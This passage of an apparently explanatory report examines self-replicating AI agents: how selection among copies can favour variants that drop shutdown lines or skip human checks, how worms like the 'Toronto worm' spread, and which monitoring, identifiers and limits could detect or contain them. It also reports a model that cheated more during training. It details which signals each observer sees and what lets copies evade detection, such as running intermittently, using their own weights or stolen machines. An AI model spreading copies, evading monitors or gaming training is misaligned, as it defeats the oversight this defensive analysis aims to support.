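This flexibility makes the agent much slower. The Toronto worm made hundreds of calls to its model for each target, whereas Slammer needed a single message. Guan and colleagues point out that this gives defenders more time, but they expect that time to shrink as inference becomes faster and models more efficient.

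The population's doubling time could shrink quickly, because faster copying attempts shorten each generation and let an agent make more copies before someone removes it. Suppose *R*, the average number of copies each agent makes, is 1.2, and faster inference halves both the time per attempt and the generation time. If agents survive as long as before, *R* rises to 2.4, and the population doubles almost ten times as fast.

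## Variation and selection among copies

The growth equation treats all copies as alike. When copies differ, the ones that spread best become more common.

Selection among copies can produce behavior that looks purposeful even if no agent planned it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problems and charged each agent for every token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a copy of one of the five most profitable agents, after a language model had reworded the copy's instructions. By the final rounds, the instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator". These lines read as though somebody was trying to save money, but nobody had told the agents or the rewording model that tokens cost anything. The agents also had no memory and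 never found out how they had done.

### Three conditions

Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist, set out the conditions for natural selection in 1970:

- variation: the members of a population differ;
- inheritance: copies tend to resemble the member they came from;
- unequal reproduction: the differences affect how many copies a member leaves.

Suppose that the engineer's coding agent summarises its notes whenever it sets up a copy, and that in a tenth of the population the summary has lost a line about shutting down spare instances. Those agents leave more instances running, so they make 1.5 copies for every 1 that the rest make. After *g* generations, their share of the population is

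0.1 × 1.5ᵍ / (0.1 × 1.5ᵍ + 0.9)

This comes to 36% after four generations and 86.5% after ten. By then the population appears to be trying to stay running, but the only change was that a summary left out a line.

A variant that averages 1.5 copies for every copy an ordinary agent makes takes over even in a shrinking population, because its share depends only on that ratio. It can also keep the population from dying out. Suppose 10 of 100 agents are variants, which average 1.2 copies each, while the ordinary agents average 0.8. The population falls to about 53 by the sixth generation, then starts to grow because most of the remaining agents are variants. An estimate of *R* based on the first few generations would have wrongly implied that the population would die out.

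### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, divides the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to copying:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

In words:

- *z* is how much of some trait an agent has, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next;
- *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves, and *w̄* is the average number;
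- Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance, is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer;
- Δ*z* is the difference between an agent's copies and the agent itself, and E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average of that difference across all agents, giving more weight to those that leave more copies.

In the example, *z* is 1 for agents that have lost the line and 0 for the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045 and the average number of copies is 1.05, so selection raises the variant's share by 4.3 percentage points in the first generation, from 10% to 14.3%. If copying is exact, the second term is zero.

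Copying was far from exact in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment. In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged agents for tokens, it fell from 37% to 10%. The researchers also ran a version without payments, removing and copying agents at random so that selection should have no effect on average. Accuracy still rose, from 38% to 67%, perhaps because rewording tended to make the instructions more elaborate. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance. If it was real, copying alone might explain about half the improvement in the first market. The fall in the second market is better evidence of selection, because selection had to overcome any tendency of copying to raise accuracy.

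Accuracy fell in the second market even though nobody paid for wrong answers. The model makes more mistakes when it doesn't write out its working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Similarly, if checking with a person takes time, selection for fast copying could remove the checks from a population of spreading agents, even if no agent was trying to avoid them.

### Where the differences come from

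Weights vary little between copies because computers copy files exactly. *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), a reply by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich to evolutionary arguments about AI, asks what would take the place of mutation. Cells correct nearly all errors in copying DNA, but the remaining errors supply biological evolution with new variants. A computer can compare a copied file with the original and send it again if a single bit is wrong.

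A random error would also be more likely to break an agent than to improve it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in von Neumann's self-copying machine, damage to the copying parts leaves the machine sterile, whereas a change to an additional part can pass to its offspring. For an AI agent, a mistake in the command that starts the model ends the lineage, but a changed sentence about when to rent a server could last for many generations.

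Most inherited differences between agents are therefore likely to be in their identity files, memories and harnesses, which agents rewrite as they work. The Toronto worm sometimes edited its own code, and in Anthropic's hardware tests, later generations did better with notes that earlier ones had left. Genes don't carry what an animal has learned to its offspring. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026) warns that AI systems could pass on what they learn and also improve themselves by design, without waiting for beneficial mutations.

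An agent could also design its successor. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, argues that this would make AI evolution radically different from biological evolution, because mutations in DNA are random. It would probably also be faster. But *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which compares random variation, inheritance of learned traits and changes that agents choose to make to themselves, concludes that greater capability may bring AI systems more quickly to whatever behaviour a mistaken objective favours, without correcting the mistake.

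Editing a successor takes some planning, though the plan can be short. An agent might shorten its instructions to save money, and its copies might then spread faster because they skip a check that used to delay them. Selection would preserve the edit whether or not the agent had foreseen the faster spread.

#### Too much error

Variation helps a lineage only if copies keep most of what worked. Suppose one in five of the variant's copies gets the missing line back, perhaps because the agent rereads the original instructions. The variant then leaves only 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 copies of its own kind for every 1 the rest leave. Its share still grows, but levels off at 40%. If one copy in three reverts, the advantage disappears, since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1.

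An advantage that depends on many instructions is easier to lose. If each instruction has a 2% chance of being garbled, and the advantage needs all of them, about 20 instructions is the limit:

1.5 × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 1.00

When copying errors are too frequent, they remove an advantage faster than selection can spread it. The self-spreading text that faded within five hops on OpenClaw had this problem, because models kept rewording it. But rewording doesn't always change behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions for every new agent, and enough of the meaning survived for selection to work.

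### Tierra

Long before language models, the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (1995), Ray hoped for growth in diversity and complexity like that of the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups first appeared.

Ray wrote the first program by hand, using 80 instructions. It found its own beginning and end, reserved space for an offspring, copied itself there, set the copy running and went back to reserve more space. Ray explains that 48 of the instructions did nothing on their own. They marked places in the program in groups of four, so that other parts could find, for example, the start of the copying routine. The simulator introduced occasional random errors.

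Some of these errors produced programs without a copying routine. Such a program could still copy itself by finding the marker at the start of a neighbour's copying routine and running the neighbour's code. These parasites were shorter than their hosts, so they took less time to copy, but they couldn't reproduce without hosts nearby.

Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran their code, the code changed the parasite's record of which program to copy, so the parasite spent its processing time copying its host. After these programs had taken over, Ray observed forms that could reproduce only in groups, followed by cheats that exploited the groups. An observer might describe these behaviors as theft, retaliation, cooperation and fraud, although none of the programs could plan.

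Tierra did not produce a digital equivalent of the Cambrian explosion, although *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray's first paper on it, had suggested that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity. Tierra's programs found ingenious ways to copy themselves and exploit one another, but they did not develop anything like general intelligence, which nothing in their environment rewarded. Because the programs could copy themselves from the start, Tierra also provides little evidence about how an AI system would acquire that ability.

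Parasites also appear in designs other than Ray's. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, used programs that copy their neighbours instead of themselves. Parasites appeared almost immediately, and 12 of the 20 populations died out. In the others, programs evolved ways to tell their own kind from parasites before copying a neighbour. Some also evolved to copy more slowly, which hurt parasites more because it took away the advantage of being short. In the run that the researchers examined most closely, the parasites nearly disappeared, which weakened selection for the defences, and parasites then returned.

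A population of AI agents could also have parasites. Many copies of the Toronto worm had no model of their own and relied on one running on another captured machine. A variant that installed only such copies would need less time for each, so it might spread faster until too few machines with a model were left to support it. Selection for fast copying could then make the whole population collapse.

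### Breeding AI and letting it run wild

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development will meet all three conditions for natural selection without anyone intending it. Companies will use many different agents, base new ones on old ones and imitate the most successful. Some companies might tell their agents never to break the law, while others might only tell them not to get caught. The agents with the looser instruction have more options, so they should do better in business, and competing companies will copy them. Hendrycks calls agents selfish if they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to.

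Hendrycks points out that the Price equation contains no biology, and so applies to AI as well. The equation describes how selection works but does not specify which traits selection favours. It also applies, for example, to a flock of sheep whose farmer breeds only from the gentlest.

In reply, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that selfishness typically results from selection that nobody directs. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. People likewise decide which AI systems to copy and which to drop. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign systems from scratch, which tangles the lines of descent that natural selection normally works on.

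They do not claim that domesticated AI is safe, since an army could breed it to kill. They also agree that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision, or went "feral", could be very dangerous. This concession matters more than the objection for an agent that spreads across captured servers, because no breeder chooses which copies survive.

In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry wrote about evolvable AI in *PNAS*. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they define it as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" settings, where people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

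They doubt that breeders can stay in control, because developers breed AI for intelligence, which might help it escape in a way that breeding for milk or meat did not help farm animals. The HUN-REN Centre, where Szathmáry works, adds that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If owners remove 90% of ordinary copies before they can reproduce, but only 85% of a variant that is slightly harder to find, then 10% of the ordinary copies survive and 15% of the variant does. This gives the variant the same 1.5-to-1 advantage as in the earlier example. A small difference in detection is therefore enough for selection to favor the variant, provided that copies inherit it.

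#### The exchange in July 2026

Boudry replied in *PNAS* that the paper overstated how close such evolution is. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the reply, examines one of the paper's main examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests it on programming problems. Boudry regards this as breeding because people chose the tests. Boudry also denies that thousands of users with different tastes amount to an ecosystem, because farmers and dog owners also practised breeding without central organisation.

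Breeders do the choosing, as this argument says, but they can select for traits they never wanted. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market produced inaccurate agents even though it charged only for length. OpenAI's main model in the July attack on Hugging Face cheated more as its training went on, and at least one training task had rewarded it for cheating. That happened through training a single model, not through selection among copies, but it is a reason not to assume that AI systems will turn out as their breeders intended.

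Boudry also notes that chess programs have become far stronger without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, but an agent can rent a server. Boudry expects that if AI did go feral, a long arms race would follow, like the one with computer viruses, in which neither side wins permanently.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that the stakes justify precaution even without certainty, and that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, so tests can miss rare disasters. The point about testing is strong, because if a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 runs, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure.

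Müller and colleagues' third point is that AI systems have already copied themselves, and they cite the Fudan and Palisade experiments. In both, the agents copied themselves because of their instructions, and Müller and colleagues concede that the copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The experiments are evidence that AI systems can reproduce, which is one requirement for evolution.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Boudry adds that evolved deception spreads because it helps the deceiver reproduce, whereas a deployed language model gains no extra copies by deceiving anyone. That may be true of a single conversation, but developers release and build on the models that pass their tests, so later models could inherit deception that helped an earlier one pass if nobody noticed it.

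Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about what to do than about how urgent it is.

### When a system becomes evolvable

The line between breeding and an open ecosystem is hard to use without a way to tell which side a system is on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can start new instances by itself;
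- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next;
- whether anything changes them, such as rewriting or further training;
- whether some versions do better than others, for example in tests, in the market or at avoiding removal;
- whether the system can reach browsers, cloud services or other outside resources.

The first four properties form a loop in which selection can act, and the fifth affects how far the results can spread. The assessment sensibly covers the whole agent, because two agents with identical weights can differ in all five. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and tools.

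Their proposed limits are mostly prohibitions, such as no unsupervised self-deployment, and give no figure for how much inheritance or variation is too much. The Price equation suggests measuring how strongly a trait affects the number of copies and how much of the trait survives copying. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cautions that the total number of harmful incidents can rise even if no agent has become more dangerous, because a larger population has more opportunities to cause harm.

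### Evidence from AI and evidence from analogy

The claims in this debate have very different support:

| Claim | Evidence from language-model agents | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Selection can change behaviour without any agent planning it | Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets | Tierra and biology |
| Selection for one trait can bring along an unwanted one | The fall in accuracy when tokens cost money | Animal and plant breeding |
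| Unsupervised copying produces parasites and deception | None yet | Tierra, Hickinbotham and colleagues' programs, and biology |
| Imperfect control breeds agents that evade it | None yet | Antibiotic resistance |
| Human selection keeps AI obedient | Mixed, since developers train models to be helpful but have also rewarded cheating | Dogs |
| Defenders and feral AI would reach a stalemate | None yet | Computer viruses and parasites |

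The analogies are weakest for predicting how a struggle would end. Boudry observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but parasites helped to wipe out many of Hickinbotham and colleagues' populations. Neither result is much evidence about agents that can redesign themselves, or about defenders who can redesign their software.

Nobody has shown that a lineage of deployed agents has evolved in this way. Showing this would require a record of which agent came from which, an inherited difference that affected how many copies each agent left, and a change over several generations larger than chance or rewording would produce. Pilgrim and colleagues had all of this, but in a simulation where the researchers did the copying. The Palisade and Toronto experiments had real copying, but their results show how far agents spread, not that inherited differences changed the population.

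The nearest case outside a laboratory may be the "awakened" persona prompts that people shared in 2025. Versions that persuaded more people to run them would have had an advantage. But without a record of the versions and how often people copied each one, nobody can tell whether selection improved the prompts or people simply shared them.

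## What monitoring would have to detect

Someone would have to know how many copies existed and which came from which to tell whether a lineage was growing, or changing as it grew. Most monitoring instead looks for behavior such as deception or attacks. It can miss expansion because every agent involved may have an ordinary reason for what it does.

Suppose 40 engineers at a company each leave a coding agent running, and each agent rents a second machine because its tests are slow, which makes 80 instances. If every instance finds its tests still slow and does the same, there are 160, and after three more rounds there are 1,280. A manager who read any one agent's log would find slow tests and a sensible response to them. The manager would see the problem only by looking at the total number of instances and their combined cost.

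Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. The specialists favoured reading transcripts that users post in public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used this method to find 698 credible incidents related to scheming in more than 183,000 transcripts. The 40 coding agents don't deceive anyone, so a search for scheming would not flag their transcripts. The specialists also recommended looking for agents that do far more than a task requires. This would catch an agent that started ten instances when three were enough, but not a population in which each agent starts one.

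Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, show how a company could lose track of its software without anyone misbehaving. They model the stock *X* of unapproved tools and scripts that agents leave behind, some of which can create more:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X*ₜ + *ρA*ₜ

Here *A* is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and *ρ* is the number of items each of them adds per month. The company retires a share *δ* of the stock each month. A fraction *φ* of the stock can create further items, at a rate *σ*. If *σφ* is greater than *δ*, the stock grows exponentially, however few employees use unapproved agents. With *σφ* at 0.10, the stock keeps growing if the company retires 5% a month. If it retires 15%, the stock settles at ten items per employee, assuming every employee uses an unapproved agent and adds one item every two months. These numbers are illustrative, and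 Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*. But the model requires no assumption about what any agent is trying to achieve.

### Who can see what

A copy depends on several organisations, and each of them sees a different part of what it does. Every sign they might notice also has an innocent explanation:

| Observer | Possible sign of copying | Legitimate activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
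| Machine owner | Inference that the owner did not expect | An employee trying out an open-weight model |
| Network operator | Very large transfers to new machines, or one machine contacting many others | Backups, or a security team's own scan |
| Cloud company | New accounts and machines with the same payment details or set-up | A start-up growing quickly |
| Model provider | Nearly identical instructions under many access keys | Customers using the same popular harness |
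| Payment firm | Many small payments to hosting companies from connected accounts | An agency paying its clients' bills |
| Model-sharing site | New machines repeatedly downloading one model | Automated software tests that start from scratch each time |

Machine owners can observe agents most closely, but they still need to distinguish them from ordinary software. Canale and Soulis tested detection on a Windows computer with 12 agents built for the purpose and nine ordinary workloads. Some of the workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same program as an agent but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based only on which programs started which, and whether they had outside connections, flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector also checked whether the outside service was a known AI provider. It flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs.

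The scanner detected an agent that ran intermittently in about one scan in three. If the scans are independent, eight hourly scans would all miss such an agent about 4% of the time. Intermittent activity therefore hinders detection more when a copy lasts an hour than when it stays for weeks. Canale and Soulis tested on a single computer and say that their test is too small to rank detectors.

Monitoring that finds an agent on a computer would still have to determine whether it belongs there. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day search that found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models, and accepting requests from the Internet. Nearly half offered models that could use tools. A home computer running a language model with tools is therefore not unusual, though its owner can remember whether they installed it.

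The Toronto worm would have been fairly easy to notice on a monitored network. Guan and colleagues report that its copies checked in over unusual connections, added their own login keys to captured machines and reused passwords from one machine to the next. They suggest monitoring networks for these patterns, but warn that the patterns result from how the team built this worm. Administrators' tools also install keys and log in to many machines with one account.

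Guan and colleagues also call for detection systems tuned to the behaviour of autonomous agents. The behavioural twins are a reason for caution about this, but not a decisive one, because Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules and accept that timing might distinguish agents from other programs, for instance if a command regularly follows the end of a model's response.

A network operator could notice the 119 gigabytes of weights that some of Air and colleagues' agents sent to a new machine, but would have little chance of noticing the 50 kilobytes that define an OpenClaw agent. But a copy of the smaller kind has to contact a model provider whenever it acts. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that monitoring traffic to these providers was "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Such monitoring can show that a machine is using a model, but developers'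 ordinary tools produce a lot of the same traffic, and a copy that runs its own weights produces none.

Model providers can usually read the instructions too, so they could notice hundreds of accounts sending almost the same identity file. Some providers let business customers switch off logging, which would remove that evidence. Cloud companies and payment firms mostly see bills. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate 5 million tokens a day, costing about $75. Few companies would query a bill of that size. A thousand such agents would cost $75,000 a day, but if each had its own account, no single bill would show the total.

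Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing mainly about cyberattacks by AI agents, argue that no single observer will have enough data, because attackers already spread their work over several models and platforms. They propose a standard format for alerts and an exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others would pool their observations. Such an exchange could also help detect expansion. A model provider might know of 300 accounts with the same instructions, and a cloud company might know of 300 new machines with the same setup. Each observation probably has an innocent explanation, but if the accounts belong to the machines, somebody should find out who started them.

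Software that flags anything unusual has a poor record. "We never really succeeded at that," a security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues, adding that human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. For self-replicating agents, those descriptions would have to come from laboratory experiments, because nobody has yet studied such agents spreading on their own outside a laboratory.

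### What to count

Observers who pooled their data would need to agree on what to measure. Five quantities would describe most of what matters about expansion:

- live copies: the number of instances running now;
- parentage: which instance, or which person, started each one;
- rate of new copies: how many instances each live copy starts per day, on average;
- resources per lineage: the computing power, money and accounts of all the copies descended from one agent, added together;
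- copies outside approved places: instances on machines or accounts whose owners have not agreed to run them.

Suppose a coding agent's lineage has 4 live copies on Monday, 6 on Tuesday and 9 on Wednesday, and each rents a machine for $2 an hour. Each copy costs $48 a day, which a manager might approve without much thought, but the lineage's daily bill has risen from $192 to $432. If the lineage kept growing by half each day, it would have about 231 copies ten days after the first count, costing about $11,000 a day.

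As with Code Red, a count made over a long period can greatly overstate the number of live copies. SentinelLABS counted 175,108 computers but saw more than a third of them only once. Censys worked with SentinelLABS on the search, and its own report, *Ollama Drama*, counted about 21,100 on a single day, roughly an eighth as many.

Changing network addresses inflated the Code Red count, but shared addresses can make a count too low. Over ten days in early 2009, about 182,800 computers in a botnet called Torpig (a group of hijacked machines under criminal control) contacted its servers from 1,247,642 addresses. Yet 9,336 of those computers, on private networks such as those in homes and offices, shared only 2,753 addresses. Each computer also sent an identifier, usually based on its hard disk, which made an accurate count possible.

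A hardware identifier would not be enough to identify an agent, because two instances can share a chip. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and distinguishes instances by such things as their history, memory and available tools. A count of machines running models would also have missed many copies of the Toronto worm, because they relied on a model running on another machine.

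To tell whether a population of agents is growing by itself, observers need to know who or what started each agent. A population could rise from 100 to 200 because 100 people each started a new agent or because the first 100 agents each started a copy, and only the second is self-replication. Observers cannot tell these cases apart just by comparing models, because two machines with the same weights most likely got them from the same website. SentinelLABS found that the same three model families dominated throughout its search, and that 40,694 computers had both Llama and Qwen2 models.

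Someone must decide what to approve before monitoring can count the last quantity, copies outside approved places. Canale and Soulis make a similar point about agents in general, that whether a tool is authorised depends on policy rather than behaviour. The engineer's company could approve up to five instances of the coding agent in one cloud account. A sixth instance would then be unapproved, even if there were a good reason to create it.

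### Identifiers, records and customer checks

An ordinary account doesn't provide these numbers. The engineer's two instances share one login, so the cloud company sees one customer with two machines. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that accounts separate only the activities of different users, and proposes giving each instance its own identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to the agent's user, developer and deployer. A service that received an instance's identifier with every request could count the running copies that contact it.

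The identifiers would need to come from outside the agent. If the coding agent copied its identifier along with its other files, both instances would have the same one and the count would be too low. The cloud company or the harness could avoid this by giving each instance a new identifier when it starts.

Chan and colleagues also discuss "identity binding", which means verifying a person or company and linking them to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without revealing the driver's identity to everyone on the road. But identifiers are useful only if other services recognise them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start with agents that deal with critical infrastructure, where governments could require identifiers. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to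 say whether identity systems for agents would work at scale.

Investigators could establish an agent's parentage from records of what started it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an existing web standard for recording the history of data, which includes a link called "actedOnBehalfOf". An investigator could follow these links back from any agent to the person at the start of the chain. However, even one job with several agents and dozens of calls produces a large record that is slow to search.

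According to *AIP* (2026), no mechanism records the handoff for later checking when one agent passes a task to another. The paper proposes a token to which each step adds an entry. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to verify an agent's ancestry. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no protocol can yet prove which person authorised an action at the third or fourth hop. The chain that Air and colleagues ran from Canada to India had three hops and took less than three hours. *AI Identity* also cites a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations said they could see all the communication between their agents.

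These proposals mainly record delegation, in which one agent passes a task and some authority to another. The coding agent starts a second instance that uses the same login, possibly without delegating anything, so a system that records only delegation could miss the new instance. It would be better to keep the record in whatever software starts the instance. Rana and Singh suggest logging high-risk actions independently of the agent and giving each variant a signature that its developer can revoke. They would also forbid agents to obtain cloud machines by themselves, but a cloud company could enforce this only if it knew when a customer was an agent.

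Customer checks at cloud companies would connect accounts to real people. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system in which cloud companies verify anyone who uses more than a set amount of computing power, log what they use and report suspicious activity. The system is meant for the training of leading models, so its threshold would be far above what one copy of an agent needs. A thousand copies, each using one or two chips, could all stay below it. A threshold on the copies' combined use would catch them, but the cloud company would first have to know that they were related.

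*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider such checks incompatible with privacy rules. It also questions whether heavy use of inference is unusual enough for a cloud company to notice. The engineer's employer would pass any identity check because it is a real company with a valid credit card. The check would still help, because the cloud company would know whom to contact about the 231 machines.

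Most of these measures fail when a copy runs on a stolen machine. The verified customer is the victim, nobody has issued the copy an identifier, and any record of who started it probably ends at the victim's login. If the copy runs an open-weight model, no model provider sees its requests either. That leaves only the network operator and the machine's owner to notice it, and the owner may be hard to find. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the computers in its search, depending on the method, and most of those computers presumably belonged to people who had simply changed a setting.

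### The false-alarm problem

Replicating agents would be very rare among all the agents in use, which makes even an accurate test unreliable. Suppose there are 1,000,000 legitimate deployments and 10 replicators. A test catches 99% of the replicators and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate deployments:

- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. Catching every real case would barely change this, because it would add only a tenth of a true alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 legitimate deployments.

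Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arrived at a similar figure for ordinary break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers produced a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve that rate while still catching most intrusions, and expected that staff who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them.

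A second test helps if its mistakes differ from those of the first. With the same error rates and independent mistakes, it would cut the 1,000 false alarms to one and leave 9.8 of the 10 replicators flagged. But a service that adds instances whenever demand rises might look like a replicator to both the cloud company and the model provider. If half of the false alarms came from such services, about 500 would remain after the second test. Checking whether anyone had approved the instances would probably remove more of these false alarms than another behavioural test.

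Identifiers would also help somewhat. If 95% of legitimate deployments had one and no replicator did, 50,000 legitimate deployments would still lack one, and only about one in 5,000 deployments without an identifier would be a replicator. Applying the original test only to deployments without identifiers would give about 50 false alarms and 9.9 true ones, so one alarm in six would be real. A small team could handle that many alarms, but this approach would miss any agent like the engineer's, which could spread with a valid identifier.

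As the replicators multiply, each alarm becomes more likely to be real, but there are also more copies to find. After seven doublings there would be 1,280 copies, 128 times as many as at the start, and the same test would produce about 1,267 true alarms and 1,000 false ones.

### What a delay costs

If a population doubles every *T* days, a delay of *D* days multiplies it by

2^(*D*/*T*)

If detection is delayed by three doubling times, there will be eight times as many copies. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, and in that time a population that doubled every three days would grow about tenfold.

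False alarms add to the delay. A team that could check 100 alarms a day would need about ten days to check the 1,010 alarms in the example. If the ten replicators doubled every three days and the team removed none until it had finished, there would be about 100 replicators by then.

Measuring growth also takes time. A rise from 4 copies to 6 to 9 over three days might be the start of sustained growth or just a busy week, and an observer would have to wait to find out. After three more days at the same rate, there would be about 30 copies. Setting a limit in advance is faster. A company that had approved five instances would get an alarm on the second day, when the sixth one started.

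## Whether spreading copies could be stopped, and what harm they could do

To contain a population of copies, defenders have to bring its reproduction number, *R*, below 1, so that copies disappear faster than they make new ones. They also have to prevent new escapes, which would keep adding to a population that was otherwise dying out.

If a measure prevents a share *x* of the copying that would otherwise succeed, *R* falls to *R*(1 − *x*). For the result to be below 1, defenders need

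*x* > 1 − 1/*R*

Stopping the spread requires preventing more than half of all copying at *R* = 2 and more than 80% at *R* = 5. Several measures can together stop the spread even if none could do so alone. For example, three measures that each independently prevent half of all copying would reduce *R* from 5 to about 0.63.

A population with *R* just below 1 can take a long time to disappear. If *R* is 0.8, a population of 10,000 copies that each last one generation would take about 41 generations to fall to a single copy, or about four months if a generation is three days. At *R* = 0.5, it would take about 40 days.

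The calculation also has to work for each kind of copy separately. Suppose 90% of a population calls one company's model and the other 10% run their own weights. If the company cuts off service, the copies that depend on it stop at once. But if the rest keep doubling every three days, the population is back to its old size in ten days.

| Measure | Copies it can stop | Copies it misses | Cost to legitimate users |
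|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on instances and spending | Those using an account that somebody gave the agent | Those on stolen machines | Work stalls at the limit until someone approves more |
| Patching and network separation | Those that break in | Those on rented machines | Downtime, and lost connections between machines |
| Withdrawing logins | Those that rely on a shared account or stolen password | Those with another way in | Every program that uses the login stops |
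| Cut-off by a model provider | Those that call that provider's model | Those with their own weights or another provider | Customers lose service if the provider flags them by mistake |
| Cleaning infected machines | Any copy that somebody can find | Hidden copies | Downtime and lost data |

### Limits set before deployment

The engineer's company could limit its coding agent to three machines. In Zhang and colleagues' heavy-load experiment, three instances were enough, so the same limit would have prevented all the surplus copies while still letting every agent finish the job. The drawback is that a service that needs a fourth machine at 3 a.m. has to wait until someone is awake to raise the limit.

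A company could also restrict what the copies may do. If the original agent can start up to ten instances, but their logins do not allow them to start any more, the lineage can never exceed 11, however good the agent is at copying itself. If every instance could start ten others, the third generation alone could have 1,000 members. This restriction would inconvenience programmers whose agents start helpers that need helpers of their own, but most could probably manage with one level of helpers.

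Expiry dates shut down copies left running after a task is finished. A machine might shut down after 24 hours unless a person renews it, though this would occasionally ruin a long job. The agent must not be able to renew the machine, because a copy with slow tests could then keep its machine running indefinitely.

AI companies can set similar limits on access to weights. 80,000 Hours reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to a model's weights, and Google DeepMind planned to do the same. Such a rule makes it harder for a closed model to escape with its own weights, but it cannot affect an open-weight model.

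### Patching and separating networks

Basic precautions can defeat an AI-assisted attack. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, gave US senators an example in September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An AI system directed an attacker towards the network that runs equipment at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A person was behind this attack, but a self-replicating agent trying the same passwords would have failed too. Gaudette added that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks effectively.

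Patching is less effective against an agent that can use several flaws. Suppose each machine starts with three flaws, and owners fix each flaw on 80% of machines. A fixed-code worm that needs one particular flaw can then infect only 20% of them. If the fixes are independent, the share with no flaws left is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

so an agent that can use any of the three can still infect about 49%. To protect 80% of machines from that agent, owners would have to fix each flaw on about 93% of them. The real difference is probably smaller, because an owner who installs one patch is likely to install the others.

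Network separation limits how far a copy can spread after it breaks in. If the Toronto worm's 33 machines had been in three groups of 11 with no connections between the groups, a worm that got into one group could have captured no more than 11 machines. Separation can also disable copies already in place. Many of that worm's copies relied on a model running on another machine and could not have done anything without that connection. But people need connections for backups, shared files and printers, and every exception made for them is a path that a copy might use.

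### Withdrawing logins and cutting off models

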